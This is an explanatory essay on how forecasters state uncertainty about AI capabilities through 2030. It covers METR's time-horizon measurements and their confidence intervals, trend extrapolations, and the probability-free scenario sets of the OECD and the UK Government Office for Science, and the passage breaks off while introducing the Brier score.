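# How forecasters express uncertainty about future AI capabilities when no statistical interval can be computed

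## What a statistical interval covers, and why a forecast of AI in 2030 cannot have one

A forecast of AI capabilities estimates which tasks AI systems will be able to complete at some future date, how reliably, and with how much human help. Investors use such forecasts when they finance data centres, and governments use them when they draft policy. Almost every forecast comes with a range, which may be a shaded band on a chart, a set of alternative scenarios, a phrase such as "low confidence", or a pair of years between which the forecaster places 80% of the probability. These ranges can look much like the error bars in a drug trial or an opinion poll, but statisticians compute those error bars from data by a known rule, and there is usually no such rule for a forecast of AI in 2030.

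Forecasters disagree about what to do when no statistical interval can be computed. Some publish scenarios and decline to give them probabilities. Others state their judgement as numbers anyway. A third group prefers words with fixed definitions and a separate rating of how good the evidence is, and a fourth wants to measure ignorance separately from probability. To judge between these approaches, it helps to know exactly what a statistical interval does. AI forecasting has one data series good enough to show this, the time-horizon measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

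### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a tool for testing stock-trading strategies, takes about eight hours.

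The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. For 21 tasks they had no usable human time, so they estimated one. Each AI system then attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a pass or a fail.

The next step turns passes and fails into one number. For each AI system the researchers fitted a curve of this form:

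p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, and h and β are values fitted to the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, had an estimated 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of about 15 minutes.

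A horizon is therefore an estimate read off a fitted curve, and the fit can change the estimate. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks of one to two hours, which would suggest a horizon above one hour. But it failed every task between two and four hours, and those failures lowered the whole curve.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each system's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. A straight line on that scale means the horizon always takes the same time to double. They found a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days.

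In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) formally define a system's horizon as a statistical quantity, the task length at which the system's success curve crosses a chosen probability. They stress that this statistical model does not include release dates. METR observed the exponential growth in horizons afterwards, in the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that pattern, but the definition of a horizon gives no reason for it to continue.

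### What the 95% refers to

A *confidence interval* is a range computed from data by a method whose ranges would contain the true value in a stated percentage of repeated samples. Suppose METR could collect a hundred new sets of tasks from the same source and compute a 95% confidence interval for the doubling time from each. About 95 of those intervals would contain the doubling time it would find with an unlimited supply of such tasks.

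METR cannot do that, so Kwa and colleagues imitated it with a bootstrap, which treats the data in hand as a stand-in for the population behind them. Their version has three levels. A computer draws families of similar tasks at random, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others drop out. It draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It then refits the horizons and the trend line and records the doubling time. The researchers repeated this 10,000 times and took the interval from the spread of the results.

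The headline interval holds the list of AI systems fixed. In a separate sensitivity analysis, the researchers also resampled the systems, tried ten combinations of statistical settings, and multiplied every task length by random noise. Most of the spread still came from the limited number of tasks and attempts.

The trend is known more precisely than any single point on it. If the sampled tasks happen to be easy, all the systems' horizons rise together and the slope of the line stays nearly unchanged. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by dropping the assumption that METR knows the human times exactly. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either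 direction. The doubling time could still change if stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested. With that reservation, the 2025 interval seems sound for METR's tasks and the AI systems of 2019 to early 2025.

### Three other kinds of range

A *prediction interval* is a range computed from data and a model, meant to contain a future observation with a stated frequency. It must be wider than the confidence interval for the trend, because new AI systems scatter around the line even if the line is exactly right. A statistician could reasonably compute one from METR's series for the next system that a leading company releases. The stated frequency would hold as long as roughly the same process produced the new system and the old ones.

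A *subjective interval* is a range to which a forecaster assigns a stated probability by judgement. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra raised the median guess to 24 hours because recent growth might have been faster than that trend. Cotra put the 20th percentile at about 15 hours and the 80th at about 40, which makes the range between them a 60% subjective interval. The forecast started from data, but Cotra chose the size of the adjustment by judgement, without a formula.

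The same post also gives METR's estimate of the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. This interval is far wider than Cotra's range, even though the model already existed, because METR had too few long tasks to estimate the horizon precisely. Cotra's range was for systems that nobody had yet released, and its width reflected how unsure Cotra felt.

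A *qualitative uncertainty band* is the loosest of the ranges. It covers the outcomes a forecaster judges plausible, but the forecaster states no probability that the truth lies inside it, so nobody can compute how often such a band should contain the truth. The OECD's four curves for AI progress to 2030 span a band of this kind.

### The doubling time has kept moving

METR has re-estimated its trend several times. A revised version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) slightly lowered the estimated doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

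| Estimate | AI systems | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, first version | 2019 to early 2025 | 170 | 212 days | 171–249 |
| Kwa and colleagues, revised version | 2019 to 2025 | 170 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 170 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 170 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 228 | 131 days | 107–161 |
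| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 228 | 89 days | – |

The latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. The January estimates of 131 and 89 days were already well below 171 days, the lower bound of the 2025 interval. Whether that means the interval failed depends on how one interprets it, which the later section on track records discusses.

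METR's January post contains two intervals that do not overlap. The interval for the old tasks, with systems from 2019 onwards, starts at 162 days, and the interval for the new tasks, with systems from 2023 onwards, ends at 161. Neither calculation contains an error. They measure different trends because an analyst has to choose a starting year and a set of tasks before resampling. METR believes that the enlarged suite probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflects a slightly different trend.

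### Carrying the 2025 interval forward five years

If the horizon starts at H and doubles every D days, then after T days it is H × 2^(T/D). For a five-year extrapolation from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon in February 2025, H is 59 minutes and T is 1,826 days.

With a doubling time of 212 days, the horizon doubles 8.6 times by February 2030 and reaches about 385 hours. That is a little over two months of full-time work, at the 167 working hours per month that Kwa and colleagues use. The slow end of the interval, 249 days, gives about 160 hours. The fast end, 171 days, gives about 1,600 hours, or nearly ten months. The slow doubling time is less than 50% longer than the fast one, but the resulting horizons differ by a factor of ten. After one year, they would have differed by a factor of only 1.6.

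An error in the starting horizon matters much less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculate both effects for a horizon of one month, starting from the 39 minutes of OpenAI's o1. Halving the starting horizon would delay the one-month mark by about 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

All of this assumes that growth stays exponential at a constant rate. The table below starts from the same 59 minutes but changes the shape of the curve or the period used to estimate its slope. The 100-hour ceiling and the 10% changes are illustrative and not based on evidence. The doubling times for 2024 systems come from METR's paper, which gave 104 days in its first version and 143 days in its second.

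| Assumption from February 2025 | Horizon in February 2030 |
|---|---|
| S-shaped (logistic) growth with a ceiling of 100 hours | 80 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 90 hours |
| **Constant doubling time of 249 days (slow end of interval)** | **160 hours** |
| **Constant doubling time of 212 days (central estimate)** | **385 hours** |
| **Constant doubling time of 171 days (fast end of interval)** | **1,600 hours** |
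| Pace of 2024 systems, revised version: 143 days | 6,900 hours |
| Pace of 2024 systems, first version: 104 days | 190,000 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 440,000 hours |

The three bold rows span a factor of ten, and the whole table spans a factor of more than 5,000. In the top row, an AI system has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person two weeks, while in the bottom row the task would take one person over two centuries.

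The doubling times on the accelerating curve in the last row shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 2,120 days, which puts an infinite horizon in December 2030. Kwa and colleagues note that an infinite horizon has a sensible meaning, since a system that could complete every task human experts can, whatever its length, would have one. If anyone ever builds such a system, growth must at some point have been faster than exponential.

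The data of early 2025 could hardly have ruled out any of these curves. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours would at that time have been growing only about 1% more slowly than the exponential. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings, a problem METR discusses in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates with new measurements. METR reasonably defends its choice of the exponential on the grounds that it fitted the systems of 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and that METR had seen no sign of a slowdown. That is a good argument for using the exponential to forecast next year's systems, but a much weaker one for 2030, because curves that agree closely over the observed years can diverge widely in the five years after.

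Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for the release of an AI system with a one-month horizon on software tasks, assuming the trend continues and carries over to real work. The revised version starts the interval in mid-2028 but ends it in mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. The calculation gives a range for the date on which the fitted line crosses one month, which applies to the release of an actual system only if both assumptions hold. In the caption of their chart, Kwa and colleagues warn that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, "which are responsible for the majority of our uncertainty."

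### What the interval leaves out

*Model-form uncertainty* is doubt about which curve or mechanism is right, rather than about the numbers within it. The bootstrap cannot detect it because each of its 10,000 rounds fits the same kind of line. If the true path bends, every round misses the bend.

The choice of curve already affects the estimated horizons of existing systems. METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, refitted the data for Claude Opus 4.6 with about a dozen alternative curves and found that reasonable choices could lower its 50% horizon by up to 35%. Most of the resulting estimates stayed inside the published interval, which was very wide. Nguyen and Fithian dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI system rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI systems, so raising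 a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates for several systems fell outside METR's 95% intervals. They add that any longer tasks built in future may not fit the logarithmic assumption either.

Forecasters can account for model-form uncertainty, and some do, by giving each of several curves a weight and combining their forecasts into one interval. This is usually better than trusting a single curve. But when several curves fit the data about equally well, forecasters have to choose the weights by judgement, and the right curve may not be included. The interval is then subjective, even though producing it takes a lot of calculation.

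The trend also depends on inputs that may change. Kwa and colleagues name three: more training of AI systems to act over many steps, the supply of computing power, and the automation of AI research. Computing power is the most likely to slow the trend. The amount used to train the leading language models grew at least 10,000-fold after OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and the researchers could not say whether many more such increases are possible within five years. Automation would speed the trend up. They expected it to become substantial once horizons reached tens of hours, and by early 2026 METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

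Some evidence suggests that this input has already shifted. METR spent part of the autumn of 2026 studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the result in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve their successors). METR found that capabilities are advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration. This is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Even so, a trend line fitted to systems from 2019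 to 2025 could reflect almost none of an effect that was only beginning to appear.

METR's tasks also differ from real work. A program can score all of them, none involves cooperating or competing with other agents, a single mistake rarely does much harm, and the environment mostly stays the same while the AI system works. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas they would give writing a good research paper between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Task lengths also depend on whose work is timed. On a handful of METR's own programming problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

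These differences certainly affect the level of the horizon, but their effect on its growth, which is what matters for 2030, is less clear. Success rates had improved about as quickly on the messier half of METR's tasks as on the tidier half, which supports the trend. But when Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a separate collection of programming problems, they got a doubling time of around 70 days instead of 104 for the same period, possibly because the collection's time estimates were too low for the easy problems. The November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by AI systems were useful, and the systems did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The series of results on such tasks is still too short to give a doubling time.

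The last thing missing is a record of past cases. A forecaster who gives the chance of rain every morning soon has hundreds of results. Such a record makes it possible to check *coverage*, the share of cases in which the truth falls inside the stated range, and *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Long-range AI forecasts have almost no such results. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the policy research organisation RAND, list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the field's main weaknesses.

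Adding more AI systems to METR's chart would not show how often five-year extrapolations of this sort succeed. The systems were built by a few companies with related methods, and they all belong to a single trend that has not yet reached 2030. Estimating a success rate would require many separate technologies that resemble AI in the relevant ways, and people disagree about which ones do.

### Uncertainty that data can shrink, and uncertainty that they cannot

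Statisticians separate *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. There is aleatoric uncertainty in the mixed third, where the outcome of any one attempt is partly luck. Uncertainty about which third a new task will fall into is mostly epistemic, because studying the task more closely could reduce it.

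More data reduce epistemic uncertainty, as METR's results show. On its old task suite, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate. After METR added more long tasks in January 2026, the ratio fell to 2.3.

*Deep uncertainty* is a situation in which experts cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes. It is largely epistemic, but more data about the present does not remove it. Sarma and colleagues use the term for forecasts of artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They observe that much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. A substantial part remains even when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions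 about timing. Better measurements of today's horizons would give them a more exact starting point, but they could still disagree about which row of the extrapolation table comes next.

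## The case for scenarios without probabilities

When experts cannot agree which curve AI progress will follow, forecasters can publish several curves and attach no probability to any of them. Two reports written for governments in 2026 do this. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four paths that AI could take. It is a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK officials five paths. These paths are *scenarios*, meaning internally consistent descriptions of the future that forecasters offer as plausible, not as predictions.

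The OECD scenarios range from a plateau near 2025 capabilities to AI systems that broadly surpass people. There are serious reasons for publishing such a wide range without probabilities, even though it can look like a failure to forecast.

### Why the authors give no probabilities

The OECD paper's main reason for not assigning probabilities is that the evidence does not rule out any of the scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues list arguments for and against each one. AI developers could probably keep enlarging their training runs until 2030, to about 10,000 times the computing power used for GPT-4, but electricity supply might start to limit growth around then. Randomised trials of AI coding assistants disagreed about whether the tools help. In trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, programmers completed 26% more tasks with the tools. In another trial, experienced programmers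 were about 20% slower with them, although they believed that the tools had sped them up. This evidence dates from October 2025 or earlier, and the later section on track records checks whether the lowest curve has held since.

The nine experts interviewed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, also had low confidence as a group in their ability to predict the rate of progress. Their expectations for 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, but all of them considered a much wider range plausible. Some thought superintelligence by 2030 was plausible, while others doubted that AI would match people even within decades. The interviews do not show that the experts would have been unable to put numbers on their uncertainty, since none of the eight questions asked for a probability.

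The Government Office for Science places estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report. It also argues more generally that scenarios suit deep uncertainty because neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve it. That claim seems too strong, because some of the doubt about 2030 will shrink as evidence arrives. The office rewrote its 2023 scenarios because so much had changed in three years.

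A better argument for leaving out probabilities is that they add up to 100% only if the outcomes don't overlap and the list leaves nothing out. The oil company Shell, which helped popularize scenario planning, avoided probabilities in the 1970s and 1980s because the distant future may contain outcomes that nobody has thought to list. Neither of the 2026 sets of scenarios meets both requirements. Hobbs and colleagues do not claim that their scenarios are exhaustive, and they point out that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau, which would combine two of them. The UK office expects the real future to contain elements of all five of its scenarios.

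A forecaster can avoid this problem by asking a narrower question, such as how long the time horizon will be in June 2030, and dividing the possible answers into bins. This works for a single quantity but works badly for a story that also covers jobs, security and relations between states, because every added detail makes the whole story less probable. Even an excellent scenario would get a probability close to zero, which readers could easily take as a reason to ignore it.

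The scenarios in both reports are also meant for stress tests, which do not need probabilities at first. Officials take a plan and work out how it would perform in each scenario. Suppose a ministry has a small programme to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. In the mildest UK scenario, AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors, and the programme might be large enough. In a harsher one, half of the displaced workers find no new employment, and the programme would certainly be too small. The ministry now knows which scenario its plan would fail in, and it can look for changes that would help in both. Probabilities will matter when it eventually has to decide how much to spend on the harsher case.

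The UK scenarios leave out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can add a policy and see what changes. Assigning a probability to one of these scenarios would therefore mean estimating how likely that future is if the government does nothing until 2030, which is a rather odd thing to estimate.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank that completed a set of AI scenarios in April 2025, considered adding likelihoods and decided against it. Its staff wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions that could lead there, rather than about which future was most probable. This reason concerns what helps readers, so it would apply even if good probabilities were available.

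### How the OECD paper arrives at its four curves

Hobbs and colleagues produced the curves late in the process. They first reviewed the research literature to identify trends in AI and the main uncertainties about them, such as whether larger models will keep improving and whether AI systems will learn to retain new skills after training. They combined this review with the interviews and standard foresight methods. The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures commented on the draft scenarios.

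Each scenario describes AI in 2030 and how it came about, gives a historical analogue, and includes scores on nine OECD capability indicators. The indicators run from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning roughly human-level performance. The best AI systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. In the lowest scenario, the scores are the same in 2030. In the highest, AI systems reach 5 on seven indicators and 4 on the two that concern physical work. In eight additional variations, some abilities run ahead of or behind the rest. One of these is a "forgetful" AI that reasons well but cannot durably learn anything new.

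They then used trend extrapolation to make the scenarios more concrete. They started from METR's measurement that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes on software tasks, and took the doubling time to be seven months. Each scenario continues the trend by a different rule. The horizons in the table follow from those two inputs if we count the 58 months from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to June 2030.

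| Scenario | Rule | 80% horizon in June 2030 | Historical analogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Plateau at double the present horizon | 52 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | about 12 hours | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Each doubling takes seven months | about 135 hours | Moore's law |
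| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | beyond the one-month cut-off, which it passes in mid-2029 | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

On the constant curve, the horizon doubles every 7 months. It therefore doubles 58/7 times, or about 8.29, in the 58 months to June 2030, and 26 minutes × 2^8.29 is about 135 hours. In Progress Slows, the first four doublings take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in total. The fifth would take another 20 months and is about three-quarters complete by June 2030, when the horizon is about 12 hours.

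In Progress Accelerates, the time horizon doubles in 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on. After about 47 months the horizon passes one month, and the authors stop extrapolating there because they assume that it is no longer a useful measure for longer tasks. The cut-off is sensible, but it hides how extreme the curve is. Without it, the horizon would reach about 47,000 hours by June 2030, which is more than 20 years of full-time work. It would become infinite one year later.

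The cut-off is also a calendar month of 24-hour days (43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours), which is much longer than a working month. If a month is 167 working hours, as METR counts it, the constant curve comes close to one month by June 2030 and the accelerating curve passes it in early 2029. The OECD paper also uses 24-hour days for shorter horizons. In its Progress Slows scenario, "2 days" for software tasks, this time at a 50% success rate, means at least 48 hours of human work, or six eight-hour working days.

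Hobbs and colleagues call their exact projections illustrative and describe the 10% figure as "relatively arbitrary". They also give dates for other assumptions. The scenario would come about in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster than the last, and it could come about in 2034 if each came only 3% faster. With no acceleration, their date is 2037.

Only the 2027 date agrees with the software series above. Starting from 26 minutes, a curve with 3% acceleration passes the one-month cut-off in about January 2031, and the constant curve does so in about November 2031. A threshold of around 20 doublings, far beyond one month, would reproduce all three dates, so they may be based on a more demanding standard.

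The top of the range depends heavily on the choice of 10% acceleration. With 3%, the horizon in June 2030 would be about 290 hours, roughly double that of the constant curve. With 10%, it would be 47,000 hours, and with 30%, it would become infinite in mid-2027.

The same rules give very uneven results when applied to six other kinds of task. In Progress Slows, the 50% time horizon for science questions passes one month by mid-2030, while the horizon for navigating websites reaches only one hour. In Progress Continues, a self-driving car can go for just one day without human intervention, because that horizon had been doubling only every 20 months. The name of a scenario therefore describes a change in pace, not a general level of ability.

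### How the UK report builds its five scenarios

The Government Office for Science starts from *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that matter greatly for the future of AI and that nobody can predict well. It uses six:

- capability: how fast AI improves, and in which areas it matches people
- distribution and model access: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, and who can use their systems
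- security: whether AI systems stay under control, and how much malicious users can do with them
- adoption: how widely people use AI and how much autonomy they give it
- labour displacement: whether AI mainly assists workers or replaces them
- global cooperation: whether states agree on common standards or drift towards conflict

For each one, the team reviewed the evidence and consulted experts, then described a low and a high outcome for 2030 as the ends of a scale from 1 to 5. Every scenario has a position on all six scales.

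| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The office warns that the ends of the scales are "not absolute minima or maxima". A score of 1 for capability still means AI systems substantially better than those of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use. A 5 for security allows for some malicious use, because nobody could prevent all of it.

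The method comes from the first set of scenarios, which the office developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. That set had five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and removed combinations whose outcomes did not make sense together, a procedure called morphological analysis. This left 13 combinations, and the experts voted for the five they considered the most diverse and informative. For 2026 the team made labour displacement a separate uncertainty and rewrote all of the scenarios.

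The experts were therefore not voting on which futures were likely, so the share of scenarios at each capability level is not a probability. Two of the five scenarios have a capability score of 1, two have a score of 3 and one has a score of 5, but this does not imply a 20% chance of a take-off. The team included two scenarios for each slower path to show that similar technology can lead to very different societies. In Slow Burn, defenders mostly keep up with AI-assisted attackers. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable, but powerful models are freely available for download and attackers generally have the advantage.

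The Centre for Future Generations used a similar procedure and gives an especially clear account of how it selected its scenarios. Its staff began with 25 factors and reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer leads its competitors by at least a year. Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The staff discarded the combinations they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten storylines, which they revised after comments from outside experts.

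In one of the futures they dropped, anyone can download powerful AI models, but nobody misuses them on a large scale. They say they left it out "not because it is unlikely, but because misuse scenarios are more relevant" for policy. This is reasonable for a planning exercise, but it means that a likely future can be missing from the set.

### What an unweighted band means

The edges of qualitative uncertainty bands like these are assumptions. The bottom of the OECD band is 52 minutes because its authors chose a plateau at twice the present horizon. A plateau at three times the present horizon would have made it 78 minutes. The Centre for Future Generations likewise assumed that the computing power in the largest training runs would at first grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in its slowest scenarios and 3.5 in its fastest, with growth slowing later. It advises readers to compare the scenarios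 with one another and not to rely on any single figure.

The two government ranges also differ at the low end. Only the OECD paper includes a future in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as in 2025. The UK report, published four months later, has a range that starts with AI systems that can complete software tasks that would take an experienced person days, which is close to the OECD's second-lowest scenario. More recent evidence probably explains some of this difference. The UK report could use METR's estimate of about 12 hours for the 50% horizon in February 2026, whereas the OECD paper had only the figure for GPT-5, a little over two hours.

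A band of this kind has no coverage rate. If the 80% horizon in June 2030 turns out to be 60 hours, it will lie between two of the OECD curves, but nobody could count that as a success for a 90% or 50% range, because the forecasters never stated a percentage. An outcome below 52 minutes would be more informative, since it would show that the forecasters had failed to imagine something that happened. Even then, they could fairly reply that they never claimed to cover every possibility. An unweighted band is therefore very hard to prove wrong, which is its most serious weakness as a forecast. This matters less if the band is only a set of test cases for policies.

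A value is not the most likely just because it falls in the middle of the band. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between the OECD's 52 minutes and 135 hours is about 11 hours, very close to the curve for Progress Slows. That curve is there because the authors chose a slowdown of 30%. A slowdown of 20% would put it at about 18 hours, and 50% at about 7. The experts did expect something like the two middle scenarios, which is some evidence that those are more likely than the extremes, but this evidence comes from the interviews, not from the positions of the curves.

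Climate scientists faced the same problem much earlier. In 2000, the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century in its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*. The panel gave none of them a probability and said that none was a "central" or "best-guess" scenario.

One of its charts nevertheless shows the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of emissions across scenarios that other researchers had published. The IPCC warns that these percentiles do not indicate how likely any level of emissions is. Many of the studies had used the same older scenario as a reference, so values near it may have been common for that reason alone, whether or not they were likely.

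The AI scenarios overlap in a similar way. Hobbs and Docherty, who are listed first on the OECD paper, both contributed to the scenarios of the Centre for Future Generations, and Hobbs also reviewed or advised on the UK report. According to the OECD, its scenarios fed into the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose writing team had commented on them. Such collaboration is normal in a small field and probably improved all of these documents. But because of it, the fact that several of them contain a slowdown, a continuation and an acceleration is not independent confirmation that the truth lies in that range.

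### Whether "plausible" hides a probability

Critics of this approach can argue that its authors use probabilities without stating them. No scenario in either report has AI systems losing most of their present abilities by 2030, presumably because the authors thought this too unlikely to include. If so, they must have had at least a vague probability threshold in mind, and "plausible" would mean "more probable than that threshold".

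The texts partly support the critics. Hobbs and colleagues argue against a complete stall by saying that some useful innovations in algorithms are likely by 2030. The Government Office for Science states as a general finding that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which is a confident prediction. Such judgements appear to have helped determine which scenarios each set included.

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) offers similar evidence from an experiment that simulated part of a scenario exercise. Some participants considered the coronavirus pandemic and others the UK housing market. The researchers asked them for high and low values that were extreme yet still "probable", extreme yet still "plausible", or extreme and "surprising". The values for "probable" and "plausible" did not differ significantly, while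 "surprising" led to more extreme ones. A follow-up analysis found that participants interpreted "probable" and "plausible" in much the same way.

This finding conflicts with scenario planners' frequent claim that thinking about plausibility leads people to consider more extreme futures than thinking about probability does. It may not carry over fully to AI scenarios, because the participants were assigning values in a simulated exercise, whereas the 2026 reports went through months of discussion and outside review in which first ideas could be questioned. Still, that process does not guarantee that the reports are free of the same habit. The UK office suggests a separate exercise in which officials consider shocks they do not expect, and the experiment gives a good reason to carry it out.

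Plausibility can mean something other than probability. The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed that people judge possible outcomes by how surprised they would be if each one happened. A person might be equally unsurprised by a plateau and by rapid growth, and these judgements, unlike probabilities, don't have to add up to a fixed total. Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that this theory supports the use of plausibility in scenarios. The theory shows that the idea is coherent, but not that the AI scenarios use plausibility in this sense, and neither 2026 report claims that they do.

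The critics are therefore probably right that judgements of likelihood help to set the edges of the band. But a threshold gives much less information than a probability for each scenario. Suppose that Hobbs and colleagues meant that each of their four scenarios has at least a 5% chance, and suppose for simplicity that the four cover every possibility without overlapping. Any one of them could have a probability from 5% to 85%. Hobbs and colleagues could consistently believe that each scenario passes the threshold and that they have no good basis for choosing a probability within that range. They can therefore defend their refusal to weight the scenarios against the objection, but they could not defend a claim to have avoided probability altogether.

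The OECD and the UK office could answer most of the criticism by stating roughly how likely an outcome had to be for them to give it a scenario. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) argues that planners should stop treating plausibility and probability as an either/or choice, and publishing this threshold would be one modest way to combine them. Readers could then see whether the two organizations disagree about the chance of a plateau or only about the threshold.

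Leaving out the weights also does not stop other people from adding them. When the UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the national scenarios for its own planning, it assumed highly capable AI as a baseline. It kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off and left out the two scenarios in which progress slows, because it wanted to study how the health system would use and govern advanced AI. This gave the slower scenarios a weight of zero in that exercise, and the department did not have to say how likely it thought they were.

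## The case for stating judgement as numbers

Anyone who plans for some futures and ignores others has given them weights, as the UK's Department of Health and Social Care did when it left out the two slower scenarios. If a judgement about likelihood is going to influence a decision anyway, the person who holds it should state it as a number that others can check, compare with their own, combine and argue with. They can do this without a dataset.

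Forecasters usually state their judgement about an uncertain date as percentiles. If a forecaster's 10th percentile for some event is 2028 and the 90th is 2060, the forecaster sees a 10% chance that it happens by 2028 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2060 or never. The years between form an 80% subjective interval. In betting terms, this forecaster should consider $10 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens by 2028.

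### What stated probabilities make possible

Once the date has passed, anyone can score a stated probability. A common method, the Brier score, counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and squares the difference between that and the probability. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is p but reports q. The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

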